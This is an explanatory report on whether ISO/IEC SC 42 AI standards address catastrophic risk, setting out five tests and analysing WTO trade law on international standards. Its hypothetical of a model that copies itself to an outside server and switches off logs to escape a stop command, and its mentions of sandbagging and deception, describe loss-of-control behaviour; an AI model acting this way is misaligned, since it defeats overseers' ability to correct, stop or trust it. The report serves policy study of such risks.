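# Whether ISO and IEC standards on AI cover catastrophic risk well enough to serve as international benchmarks

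## What are the ISO and IEC standards on AI, and what would covering catastrophic risk mean?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental bodies in Geneva that publish international standards, which are voluntary rules or guidelines on anything from screw threads to hospital equipment. The IEC, which dates from 1906, covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO, which dates from 1947, covers most other fields. Computing spans both areas, so they share a committee for it, Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1). A JTC 1 subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42 for short), writes the standards on artificial intelligence.

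SC 42 standards are voluntary, but they gain force when a law, contract or company policy refers to them. World trade law also presumes, unless someone shows otherwise, that a national product rule in accordance with a relevant international standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The content of the standards therefore matters, especially for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the systems that run on them), because some of the harms people fear from it would be very large.

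### How SC 42 makes a standard

The governing boards of ISO and IEC took up JTC 1's proposal for the subcommittee in November 2017, and SC 42 first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States and the British Standards Institution for the United Kingdom. Companies, universities and campaign groups have no vote of their own, but their staff take part as experts appointed by a national body or through one of SC 42's more than 80 liaisons with other committees and outside organisations such as UNESCO. In November 2024 the chair and the committee manager came from ANSI, and people from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China led the five main working groups.

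A standard moves through numbered stages. Members vote on whether to take up a proposal (stage 10), a working group writes a draft (20), and the subcommittee's members comment on it (30). All national bodies then vote on a Draft International Standard (40), which passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A final draft may go to one more vote under the same rule (50) before the standard is published (60). ISO and IEC also aim for consensus, which they define as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity.

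ISO/IEC 42001, the best known of the AI standards, took this route. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, then approved a study to justify it in April 2020 and the project plan that October. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023.

### Requirements, guidance and reports

In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation, which it can decline. Some International Standards contain requirements that an auditor can check, while others offer only guidance. Readers cannot tell from a standard's number which kind it is.

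SC 42 also issues two lesser kinds of document. A technical specification (TS) is used when a subject is still developing or when members cannot yet agree on a full standard. It may contain requirements. A technical report (TR) is purely informative. It can describe methods and collect examples, but it contains no requirements to conform to.

The table lists the documents most relevant to catastrophic risk, with their status in ISO's catalogue of SC 42 projects as of June 2026.

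| Document | Subject | Kind | Status, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | Standard with requirements | Published |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | Guidance standard | Published |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | AI system impact assessment | Guidance standard | Published |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that audit and certify AI management systems | Standard with requirements | Published |
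| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Technical specification | Published |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI systems | Technical report | Published |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, parts 1–3 | Functional safety: requirements, guidance, examples | Technical specifications | Committee drafts, comment period over (30.60) |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight of AI systems | Guidance standard | Final draft, awaiting approval (50.00) |
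| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Testing of AI: overview | Technical specification | Published |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Testing of AI: verification and validation | Technical specification | Draft, awaiting approval (50.00) |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Testing of AI: red teaming | Technical specification | Early work (20.00) |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Testing of AI: quality of text-generating systems | Technical specification | Early work (20.00) |

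A management system, the subject of 42001, is the way an organisation sets policies, assigns duties, manages risks and reviews itself. Functional safety concerns the parts of a machine or control system, such as an emergency brake, that must work correctly to keep people from harm. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

SC 42 is also developing a specification on risks in generative AI (TS 25568) and a standard on the data that an AI incident report should contain (25870). No title in the catalogue mentions frontier models, dangerous capabilities or catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the standards don't cover these topics, since a standard with a broad title can contain a specific clause. The texts are harder to check than the titles because ISO and IEC charge for most of them.

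### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The most concrete legal definition comes from California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the state enacted in September 2025. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

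- It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The law defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning.

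The European Union's AI Act uses the term systemic risk, which it defines without a casualty figure. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, describes it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European definition also covers more kinds of harm, since a model could pose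 a systemic risk to fundamental rights without injuring anyone.

The United Kingdom's National Risk Register sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The gap between 50 casualties and 1,000 deaths is large, but it matters little when judging a standard, because a developer that seriously investigates whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon will find the danger whichever figure the law uses. It matters more whether the standard leads the developer to investigate how such harm could happen.

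One of them is a dangerous capability, an ability that could enable catastrophic harm. Suppose a model can help a person with basic laboratory training get past the practical mistakes that would otherwise stop them from making a biological weapon. The model has not failed in the ordinary engineering sense, because it did what the user wanted and did it well.

Another catastrophic risk is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. This can happen without a malicious user. Suppose a company lets a model run its software experiments. To keep a task going, the model copies itself to an outside server and switches off the log that would have revealed the copy. When staff send the stop command, they stop only the version they know about.

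### Where the yardstick comes from

AI companies already write about these dangers in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie capability thresholds to tests, safeguards and decisions to proceed or stop. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had followed by June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Companies revise them often. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists Anthropic's policy at version 2.2 and Google's at version 3.0 by late 2025.

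The frameworks focus on risks that a model increases beyond what existing tools allow, and that have a credible path to severe, large-scale harm that could be fast or irreversible. They leave most AI problems to other policies. The Forum sees consensus on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, including models pursuing aims that conflict with human intentions. Each Forum member covers at least two of these areas.

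The other main source is the Safety and Security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote for the European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter is for providers whose models carry systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

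The chapter's ten commitments centre on a cycle in which the provider identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the cycle. It then explains its reasons for proceeding in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI.

This chapter is a natural point of comparison for ISO and IEC standards because its drafters expected the comparison. They wrote that companies that sign the Code might use international standards to meet their commitments, to the extent that those standards cover the same matters. The drafting chairs also called the chapter a possible starting point for global standards, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

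The chapter could be considered too strict a standard for this comparison. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described it as a minimum standard that nonetheless goes far beyond current industry practice. It would be unfair to fault SC 42 for omitting something that only the EU wants, so the five tests below also draw on company frameworks and SB 53. They leave out harmful manipulation of public opinion or decision-makers, which the Code covers but SB 53's definition and the Forum's list do not. They also leave out the theft of models by outsiders, on which the Code has detailed rules, because ISO and IEC deal with information security mainly in a different subcommittee.

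### The five tests

A standard covers catastrophic risk to the extent that the answer to these questions is yes.

1. Does it make a developer look for catastrophic hazards?
2. Does it require thresholds that trigger safeguards or a halt?
3. Does it require rigorous evaluation of capabilities?
4. Does it address loss of control, including in models that a company uses only internally?
5. Does it require independent checking and incident reporting?

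Identifying hazards comes first because later steps can't address a danger that nobody has considered. Under the Code, a provider compiles its own list of possible systemic risks from evidence about the model and similar models. It must then add four that the drafters named: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how it might cause harm. Company frameworks rely on a similar exercise, threat modelling, in which analysts trace the steps from a model to a disaster and ask who might take them.

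Finding a hazard achieves little, though, unless the finding can change what the developer does. Samwald and colleagues have providers define measurable capability tiers for each of the four named risks, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. A provider may keep developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a margin for error. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and, if necessary, restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. Company frameworks have a similar "if-then" structure. They use one threshold to identify when a model could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, and another to decide whether the safeguards are good enough to continue.

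METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers an example in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer. A model reaches the template's cyber threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer must have security that would keep most malicious attackers from stealing it. The developer must also check who outsiders are before letting them use the model's advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be sufficient, and the Code does not prescribe the safeguards or the threshold.

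To pass test 2, a standard must require developers to set a threshold in advance, with a consequence for crossing it. SC 42 need not choose a number, since developers set their own tiers under the Code. A standard could pass whether developers judge acceptable risk against a fixed baseline or against what rival models already make possible. Developers still dispute which to use. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed baseline can handicap a careful company while others race ahead, and that a baseline that moves with rival models invites "risk creep".

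Test 3 is needed because a threshold also depends on the measurement behind it. The Code calls for evaluations with internal validity (the result is accurate in the test setting), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside that setting) and reproducibility. The hardest part is elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Evaluators have to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and guard against sandbagging, in which a model underperforms because it detects a test. They also need adequate computing power, enough time and, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The drafters thought at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

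Ordinary product testing is a poor substitute for assessing dangerous capabilities. It measures whether a system does its intended job, and the finished product's refusal of a request is little evidence of what the model could do once someone removes its safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't set a standard of rigour comparable to the Code's. Test 3 therefore relies on the Code more than the other tests do.

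The Code describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and models that build or improve other AI systems. The chapter's security rules count AI models as possible insider threats, along with disgruntled employees, and call for sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to keep a model from copying itself elsewhere.

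Test 4 includes internal use because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it. A standard whose duties begin at release would not meet this half of the test. The Code covers internal use somewhat indirectly. Providers run lighter checks throughout development, and "use" includes their own use, but the fixed deadline for a first full assessment is just before a model goes on the market. SB 53 more plainly requires a large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments every three months, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule.

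Independent checking matters because a developer has a financial interest in the result. The Code requires that evaluators who are financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider also test the model, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the provider searches and finds nobody qualified. SB 53 requires only that a large developer describe its approach to using third parties, and does not explicitly require it to use them. Checkers also have to examine the model itself, because confirming that a company has an evaluation procedure does not show whether the model can help build a weapon.

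Both texts require incident reports, with different deadlines. The Code's clock starts when the provider learns of its model's involvement:

| Event | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code: serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Code: a death | 10 days |
| Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
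| SB 53: critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| SB 53: incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

Test 5 requires the report to go to someone outside the company soon enough for them to act on it. The exact number of days is secondary.

### Should a general standard have to name hazards?

People who write ISO and IEC standards have a reasonable objection to listing catastrophic hazards in them. Their management and risk standards are for every kind of organisation, and a hospital that buys a scheduling tool has no use for a page on biological weapons. Such a list would also become outdated. And if a standard already requires an organisation to find and treat all its significant risks, then a frontier developer must address weapons and loss of control even if the standard doesn't name them.

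Much of this is right. Providers under the Code also begin with an open-ended search. The drafters added the named risks to it, which suggests they did not trust the search alone. But they were writing for a small audience, while SC 42 writes for many thousands of companies. According to the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter.

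So the five tests accept a general duty in place of a list of specific risks, provided that it would force the same work. Suppose a frontier developer tries in good faith to meet every requirement of a standard, but thinks only about bias, privacy and reliability. The general duty is too loose if the developer could claim conformity without ever asking whether its model helps people make weapons, and sufficient if an auditor would have to send it back to do so.

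The difference between "shall" and "should" also matters here. A guidance standard might describe the right evaluations without requiring anyone to run them. Each document therefore has to be judged both on whether it contains the right work and on whether an organisation that claims to follow it must do that work.

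## What legal weight do WTO rules give an international standard?

In the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement), members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), most of them national governments, agreed to take account of technical standards when they regulate products. Other bodies write these standards, as the WTO publishes none itself. The agreement covers technical regulations, which are mandatory government rules on product characteristics or related production methods. It also covers voluntary standards and conformity assessment, which is any procedure for checking that a product meets requirements, such as testing or certification. It excludes services, so it is not obvious how far it applies to rules on AI.

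Only a WTO member can bring a dispute, so a company that objects to a foreign rule has to persuade a government to complain on its behalf. A panel hears the case, and for most of the WTO's history a standing Appellate Body reviewed panels' legal findings. A member that loses has to change its rule or risk trade retaliation. An international standard therefore has legal weight at the WTO to the extent that it affects a government's chance of losing a dispute.

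Under Article 2.4, a government that disregards a relevant standard may lose a dispute for that reason alone, while Article 2.5 helps a government that follows one defend its rule. *Tuna* (2012), a commentary published on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, calls these effects "offensive and defensive". Both articles build on a more basic rule in Article 2.2.

### The basic rule on trade restrictions

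Article 2.2 forbids technical regulations that are "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective". Its examples of legitimate objectives are national security, preventing deceptive practices, and protecting human health or safety, animal or plant life or health, and the environment. The list is open, so a government can defend other aims.

The leading interpretation comes from US–Tuna II, a dispute between Mexico and the United States. In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and some fishing crews catch the tuna by chasing the dolphins and encircling them with a net. The United States did not let sellers label tuna caught this way "dolphin-safe". Mexico argued that this was stricter than necessary and proposed that the United States also allow a label based on an international agreement, which let crews encircle dolphins under certain conditions.

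In its 2012 report, the WTO Appellate Body explained how to judge a claim that a rule restricts trade more than necessary. A panel considers how much the rule contributes to its objective, how much it restricts trade, and how grave the consequences would be if the objective went unmet. In most cases it then compares the rule with an alternative, which has to restrict trade less, make an equivalent contribution to the objective, and be reasonably available to the government. The complaining country has to prove its claim.

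Mexico's alternative failed because it would have protected dolphins less. Encircling dolphins harms them even when none visibly die, and Mexico's proposal would have let more tuna caught this way carry the label. The Appellate Body also relied on the agreement's preamble, which lets countries protect life and health "at the levels" they consider appropriate. A complainant therefore has to identify an alternative that restricts trade less but achieves as much.

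This reading is fairly favorable to a government that wants to prevent a catastrophe, because panels have to consider how serious a failure would be. But a grave risk does not justify a badly designed rule. If a cheaper test would reveal a dangerous capability just as reliably, a complainant could propose that test as its alternative.

### The duty to use a standard as a basis

Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates must use the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for its regulation if the standard exists or its completion is imminent. The government may depart from the standard if using it would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" way to achieve its legitimate objective. The article lists climate, geography and technological problems as reasons, but it introduces them with "for instance",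 so other reasons may also qualify.

The agreement does not define "imminent". Completion of ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight would plausibly count, since the standard was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. Completion of the specification on red teaming would not, since SC 42 had barely begun to draft it.

EC–Sardines (2002) is the main case on what "as a basis" means. According to Matsushita (2003), in *ＥＣの鰯の表示*, a Japanese analysis of the case, a 1989 regulation of the European Communities (EC) reserved the name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives around Europe. But a 1978 standard of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations' food standards body, let sellers use the name for other species with a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru exported one of these species, *Sardinops sagax*, which lives off Peru and Chile, and complained about the regulation.

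The WTO Appellate Body looked for a very strong and very close relationship between the EC's regulation and the standard, not just the rational relationship that the EC argued was enough. It held that a standard cannot be the basis of a regulation that contradicts it. The EC also had to use all the parts of the standard relevant to the subject. It could not rely on the part that reserved the plain name for the European species while ignoring the part that allowed qualified names for other species, which the EC's regulation banned.

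Regulators still have some freedom, because the Appellate Body did not require them to copy the standard. They can base a rule on a standard and add to it. Cases are harder when a government adds so much that its rule no longer resembles the standard. EC–Sardines does not resolve these cases, because the rule there plainly contradicted the standard by banning something the standard permitted.

The case also settled who has to prove that a standard is effective and appropriate. The panel had required the EC to show that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate. The Appellate Body reversed this, according to a case summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. Peru had to show that the standard was both effective and appropriate for the EC's objectives. A standard is effective if it can achieve those objectives and appropriate if it is a suitable means of doing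 so.

Peru succeeded anyway. The EC wanted to protect consumers, keep the market transparent and ensure fair competition, and its case depended on the claim that Europeans understood "sardines" to mean only the European species. The evidence did not support that claim for most EC countries, so shoppers could tell what they were buying from a label with a qualifier. In 2003 the EC changed its regulation to let sellers use the name "sardines" for other species together with their scientific names.

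In US–COOL, a case about country-of-origin labels on meat, the panel found by contrast that the United States did not have to use an international standard. The United States required retailers to tell shoppers where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Mexico pointed to a Codex standard on food labels, under which a second country becomes a food's origin if processing there changes the food's nature. Beef from a steer born and raised in Mexico but slaughtered in Texas would therefore be American. The panel accepted that the United States wanted to inform shoppers about every stage of the animal's life, and found the Codex standard ineffective and inappropriate for that purpose. The Appellate Body's 2012 report dealt with other claims, and the United States lost on discrimination against imported livestock.

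These cases differed in whether the standard could achieve the regulator's aim. The EC wanted consumers to know what fish they were buying, and the Codex standard served that aim. The United States wanted consumers to have information that the Codex standard on labels would not provide. A government that regulates AI to prevent mass casualties could similarly argue that a standard dealing mainly with good management would not achieve its aim, but it would have to show that this aim really was different from the one the standard serves.

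Under Article 2.4, a government can lose a dispute for departing from an international standard if the complainant shows that the standard would have achieved the regulation's aim. The article does not make the standard binding by itself. A government that has no regulation on a subject has no duty to turn the standard into law, and companies have no duties under the article.

### The presumption for rules that follow a standard

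Under Article 2.5, a government's regulation is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it is "in accordance with relevant international standards". A complainant can rebut this presumption with evidence.

The presumption in Article 2.5 that a regulation does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade applies only if the regulation has one of the objectives explicitly named in Article 2.2. Preventing deaths or protecting national security qualifies, but preserving media pluralism probably would not. The regulation must also be "in accordance with" the international standard, which suggests a closer match than the phrase "as a basis for" in Article 2.4. In EC–Hormones (1998), a case under the WTO's separate agreement on food safety, the Appellate Body drew a similar line between measures that conform to a standard and those merely based on one. A government might therefore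 meet its duty under Article 2.4 by using a standard as a basis, without qualifying for the presumption.

The presumption also protects a government only against the claim that its rule is an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government that copies a standard word for word can still break Article 2.1 if it enforces the rule more harshly against imports than against similar domestic products.

Article 2.5 does not presume that a rule stricter than an international standard restricts trade unnecessarily. The complainant still has to prove that the rule restricts trade more than necessary, just as it would if no standard existed. The government only loses the presumption in its favor that it would have had if its rule had followed the standard.

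Australia–Tobacco Plain Packaging shows how hard it can be to get that help. Australia required cigarette packs to look uniform and drab. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained. Australia invoked the presumption, arguing that its law followed guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which recommend that governments consider plain packaging.

In 2018 the panel ruled that Australia had not shown the guidelines to be a "standard" on plain packaging under the TBT Agreement. The guidelines presented plain packaging as one of many measures for governments to consider, and left much of the detail to them. A government that claims the presumption must therefore show that it applies, and a document can fail to trigger it even if it comes from a respected international body, addresses the same problem as the regulation and supports the regulation's approach.

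Australia still won. The complainants proposed alternatives to plain packaging, such as higher taxes and a higher minimum age for buying tobacco. According to the WTO's *Australia*, a one-page summary of the case, the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that plain packaging could contribute meaningfully to public health and that none of the alternatives restricted trade less. The Appellate Body found that the panel had underestimated what the alternatives could contribute, but this did not change the result. The appeal report, the WTO's *Australia* (2020), addresses only one TBT rule, Article 2.2, so the panel's finding on the presumption stood.

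The guidelines were still of some use, because the panel treated them as factual support for Australia's policy. An expert body's recommendations can help show that a rule is likely to work even when they carry no presumption. Australia's victory also suggests that a government with good evidence can defend its rule without the presumption. But the dispute took years and required extensive expert testimony, so a smaller country might reasonably prefer to follow a standard.

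### Tests, certificates and voluntary standards

The agreement has parallel rules for governments that require proof that a product is safe. Article 5.1.2 forbids conformity assessment procedures that are stricter than necessary to give the importing country adequate confidence. Article 5.4 requires governments to use relevant guides or recommendations from international standards bodies as a basis for their procedures, unless these are inappropriate.

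The agreement's third annex extends a similar duty to organisations that write voluntary standards. This Code of Good Practice is for national and regional bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. Members must make sure that their central government standards bodies comply with it, and take reasonable measures to bring others into line. The three provisions name different grounds for departing from international work:

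| Provision | What it applies to | Grounds it names for departing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2.4 | Technical regulations | Climate, geography, technological problems |
| Article 5.4 | Testing, certification and other checks | National security, deceptive practices, health or safety, environment, climate, geography, technological or infrastructure problems |
| Annex 3, paragraph F | Voluntary national and regional standards | Insufficient level of protection, climate, geography, technological problems |

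None of these lists is complete, but the differences could matter. Under Article 5.4, a government that wants stricter testing can cite national security or human safety, provided that it explains itself on request. Standards bodies can cite an "insufficient level of protection". Article 2.4 lists none of these grounds, so a government defending the content of a regulation has to argue more generally that the standard would not achieve the regulation's aim, as the United States did over meat labels.

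Article 5 contains no equivalent of the presumption either. A government that copies an international guide on certification has met its duty under Article 5.4, but its procedure is not presumed acceptable if another country calls it excessive. Following the guide would probably still be useful evidence in the government's defense.

Under Annex 3, standards bodies must also allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft, avoid duplicating international work and, on request, explain why they need to deviate from an international standard. They can write a stricter standard if they have reasons. The code mainly makes international work the starting point, so an early ISO or IEC standard influences later national ones even where no government has regulated.

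### What makes a standard international

The duty and the presumption depend on an "international standard", a term the TBT Agreement does not define. In US–Tuna II, the Appellate Body drew a definition from Annex 1 of the agreement and an older ISO/IEC guide to terminology.

Annex 1 defines a standard as a document from a recognised body that provides, for common and repeated use, "rules, guidelines or characteristics for products ...". Compliance is voluntary. Because the definition includes guidelines, a document that uses "should" and never "shall", such as ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance standard on AI risk management, is not excluded for that reason alone. But under the Plain Packaging panel's decision, calling a document "guidelines" is not enough to make it a standard.

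Under the same annex, a body counts as international only if the relevant organisations of every WTO member can join it. The Appellate Body combined these elements and held that an international standard must come from a body that has recognised activities in standardisation and is open to all those organisations.

It also gave weight to a decision that the WTO's TBT Committee, on which every member sits, took by consensus in 2000. The decision sets out six principles for the development of international standards:

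- **Transparency:** interested parties can find out about the work and comment on it.
- **Openness:** membership is available without discrimination, at every stage of a standard's development.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process does not favour a particular supplier, country or region.
- **Effectiveness and relevance:** standards respond to regulatory and market needs.
- **Coherence:** bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work.
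- **Development dimension:** poorer countries have a real opportunity to take part.

The panel in EC–Sardines treated this decision as a statement of policy preference. Ten years later, the Appellate Body gave it more force by ruling that it could count as a later agreement between the members on how to interpret the treaty. If a body follows the six principles, it is easier to show that its work is recognised, but the Appellate Body did not require every standard to meet all six.

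Mexico's case failed on openness. It relied on the "dolphin-safe" definition of the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), whose parties included countries that fished in the region. Other countries could join, but only by invitation, and the existing parties had to agree to each invitation by consensus. Mexico called this a formality. The Appellate Body replied that it would be one if an invitation followed automatically whenever a country expressed interest, and Mexico had not shown that. The AIDCP was therefore not an international standardising body, and the United States had no duty under Article 2.4 to use its definition. (The Appellate Body still found that the American labelling rules discriminated against Mexican tuna, in breach of Article 2.1.)

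Other parts of the ruling make it easier for new bodies to qualify. Setting standards need not be a body's main business, and even a single standard can be enough. Wide participation counts in a body's favour because the resulting duties apply to all WTO members, including those that took no part.

The case law is less clear on whether a standard must be adopted by consensus. In EC–Sardines, the Appellate Body upheld the finding that a standard can qualify even if a body adopted it without consensus. In US–Tuna II, it said it did not need to decide whether an international standard must be "based on consensus". It also left open whether a standard must be available to the public, which may matter to bodies that charge for their texts.

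ISO and IEC are in a much stronger position than the AIDCP because they admit national standards bodies from around the world and have written standards for decades. A government could still argue that a specific committee had favoured certain interests or excluded others, but it would need evidence about how the committee developed the standard.

### A newer case about a risk that ISO left out

A WTO panel returned to these questions in *European Union and Certain Member States* (2024), a dispute that Malaysia brought over palm oil. When farmers grow fuel crops on land that used to produce food, others may clear forests to grow the missing food, which releases carbon. The European Union limited how far biofuels with a high risk of causing this indirect land-use change could count towards its renewable energy targets. Malaysia argued that the EU should have used four ISO standards on life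 cycle assessment, carbon footprints and bioenergy.

The panel followed the established approach to Article 2.4, under which a complainant has to show that a relevant international standard exists or is imminent, that the government did not use it as a basis, and that the standard would not be ineffective or inappropriate. The panel also accepted the four ISO documents as international standards. Both sides agreed that they were, so the case did not test ISO's status rigorously, but the panel checked the documents against the definition from US–Tuna II and saw no reason to disagree.

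The dispute was partly about the ISO standard on carbon footprints, which left indirect land-use change out of its required calculations. A note said that studies should include it "once an internationally agreed procedure exists". Malaysia took this to mean that governments should not act on the risk until then.

The panel rejected that reading. The note used "should" rather than "shall" and did not contain the words "only once". Under ISO's own drafting rules, notes give information and cannot set requirements. Elsewhere in the standard, users were to consider including the effect and to document it separately if they calculated it. The omission reflected a continuing scientific debate about measurement, and the standard did not prohibit anyone from taking the risk into account.

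This is probably the most useful ruling for judging AI standards. It shows that a panel will read an ISO standard closely enough to distinguish a requirement from a note. It also suggests that a government does not contradict a standard merely by acting on a risk the standard omits. The result might differ if a standard explicitly discussed a safeguard and recommended against it.

The WTO panel concluded that Malaysia had not established a breach of Article 2.4 or shown that the EU's measures restricted trade more than necessary. One of the three panellists dissented on the second point, finding that the aim was not exclusively legitimate. The EU lost on other grounds. It had not reviewed its data on time, and flaws in its criteria for low-risk fuels led to arbitrary discrimination. It also had not notified other members of the proposed measures or organised a process for comments.

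Those last failures involve duties that depend partly on whether a regulation follows a standard. Under Article 2.9, a government must notify other members of a draft regulation and consider their comments if the draft may significantly affect trade and either no relevant standard exists or the draft departs from one. In an urgent case involving safety or national security, the government may skip some of these steps at first. A government that goes beyond a standard therefore takes on extra procedural work, and it can lose a dispute for neglecting this work even if its rule is justified.

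WTO members adopted the panel's report on 26 April 2024. The Appellate Body could not review it because it had stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked appointments and left it with too few members. Panels usually follow the Appellate Body's earlier rulings but are not strictly bound by them.

### The order of questions

Panels vary the order in which they take these issues. The palm oil panel dealt with Article 2.4 before Article 2.2. In Plain Packaging, the McCabe Centre, an Australian institute for law and cancer, places the presumption after the regulation's objective and before its effects. For a dispute that involved all of them, a sensible sequence would be:

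1. Is the measure a technical regulation? If it is a procedure for testing or certification, the panel turns to the parallel rules in Article 5.
2. Does a relevant international standard exist, or is one about to? The panel examines whether the document is a standard, whether it covers the subject of the regulation, and whether it comes from a recognised body open to all WTO members.
3. Did the government use the relevant parts of the standard as a basis? A contradiction between the two means that it did not.
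4. If it did not, has the complainant shown that the standard would be an effective and appropriate way to achieve the government's objective? If so, the government has broken Article 2.4.
5. Is the objective legitimate, and is it one of those that Article 2.2 names?
6. If it is a named objective, has the government shown that its regulation is in accordance with a relevant international standard? If so, it gets the presumption.
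7. Has the complainant proved that the regulation restricts trade more than necessary, given the gravity of the risk and the available alternatives? If the presumption applies, its evidence must also overcome that.
8. Did the government treat imports fairly and, where Article 2.9 applies, notify other members and consider their comments? Following a standard is no defence to discrimination.

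## Does that weight apply to rules on AI?

That weight probably applies to some rules on AI, but no WTO panel appears to have ruled on an AI law. The duty to use international standards and the presumption both come from an agreement on goods, and both apply only to technical regulations, which set product characteristics or related production methods. A law on frontier AI might regulate a model that people access over the internet, or govern how a company manages itself. Either could put the law outside Articles 2.4 and 2.5.

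### Is a frontier model a good or a service?

A car with an AI driving system is a good, and so is a robot receptionist. Sekine (2024) explains in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that lawyers have little trouble applying the rules on goods when AI is part of a physical product. But a chatbot that runs on computers in Oregon and answers a customer in Brazil looks much more like a service. The WTO Secretariat's *Trading with Intelligence* (2024) describes the development and implementation of AI as "at its core, a computer service", though this view doesn't bind WTO members or panels.

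The hard cases are those where a company can sell the same thing as a product or as a service. Sekine's example is car navigation, which drivers can get from a dedicated device or a phone app. The EU has sided with countries that would apply services rules in such cases, although its AI Act mainly treats AI systems as products. A similar problem arises when customers download a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and run the model themselves, since the developer could ship the same file on a disk. Most leading developers keep their best models on their own servers, which strengthens the case for services rules.

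The AI Act covers both AI systems inside physical products and stand-alone systems, so a panel might apply different agreements to different parts of it.

### How much weaker are the rules on services?

Article VI of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers licensing rules, qualifications and "technical standards", which here means government requirements, not ISO documents. Negotiators have used a working definition that includes the characteristics of a service and "the manner in which it is supplied". Sekine thinks the AI Act's requirement of human oversight could fit this definition. A duty on a developer's organisation might fit too, if it affects how the developer supplies the model.

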